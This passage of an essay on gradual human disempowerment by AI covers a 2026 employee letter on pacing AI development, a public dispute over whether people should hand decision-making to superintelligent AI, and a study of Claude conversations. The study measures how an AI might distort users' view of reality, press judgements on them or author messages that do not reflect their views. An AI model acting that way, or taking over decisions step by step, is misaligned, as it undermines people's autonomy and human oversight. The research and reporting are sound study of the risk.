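*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a less hopeful possibility, in which governments concentrate on conspicuous issues with minor consequences, and people keep their votes but lose the expertise to challenge AI's decisions. A data centre is conspicuous, but a hospital looks the same from the street after it starts letting software decide which patients to treat first.

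### The pacing letter and the argument over handing over power

Employees of AI companies have objected for reasons closer to the ones Jedlička has in mind. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were acting on what they expected AI to become, as people would in a social singularity.

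Their employers then took up the subject. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Jedlička expects this kind of countermobilisation.

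The letter shows that people with inside knowledge and a financial interest in AI can still raise an alarm. But it was about the pace of AI development, and even if a government slowed that, every company could go on delegating more to the models it already had. Signing was also a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to do the work. In early December, Amodei's plan was still a proposal, so nothing in it had yet met Jedlička's stricter test of an actual change of course.

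On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think people will eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Without naming Anthropic, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

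According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

The argument is evidence that openly supporting a transfer of power would have embarrassed any of these leaders. It is much weaker evidence of what their companies will do, since all of them sell systems that make decisions for customers. Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a car, but it is less helpful against gradual disempowerment, in which AI comes to govern by completing one task after another without anyone voting to put it in charge.

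Some people who build AI seem to accept a transfer of power. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports Teslo's account of an engineer at an AI lab who expected human authority to disappear and thought this better than extinction. One secondhand account can't show how common this attitude is, but it illustrates a reason for not resisting that is unrelated to ignorance or profit, much like the successionism that worries Critch.

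### How people delegate to Claude

What people do when an AI offers to decide for them is more informative than their opinions about handing over power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. The team rated each conversation using software designed to protect users' privacy. Two of its members, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment".

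They looked for three ways in which an AI might lead someone astray. For example, a woman might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The AI could convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It could press her into a judgement about nature and jobs that isn't really hers. Or it could write a letter to the council that she sends even though it doesn't express her view.

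Under this definition, neither asking for help nor losing a skill counts by itself. For example, a sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters to the definition.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health.

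Even a low rate can affect many people. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week with an AI, and one in 2,000 of those conversations was severe, there would be 400,000 severe conversations every week.

Some users had Claude write their romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with instructions about emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Others addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

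Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users sent feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which supports the worry that customers will prefer advisers who mislead them. But the ratings don't show whether users were still glad of the conversations a month later.

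The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because chat logs rarely include what people did next. Chat logs also can't be used to tell whether people are losing influence over companies or governments. An accountant who lets Claude do the books and is happy with the result wouldn't count as disempowered, yet the economic scenarios depend on this ordinary kind of delegation. The low rates are therefore reassuring about people's private lives but provide little evidence about the economy.

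Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AIs will compete with people working alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their human members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want.

In a few conversations, users who had sent messages written by Claude later realised what had happened and regretted sending them, including one who wrote, "It wasn't me."
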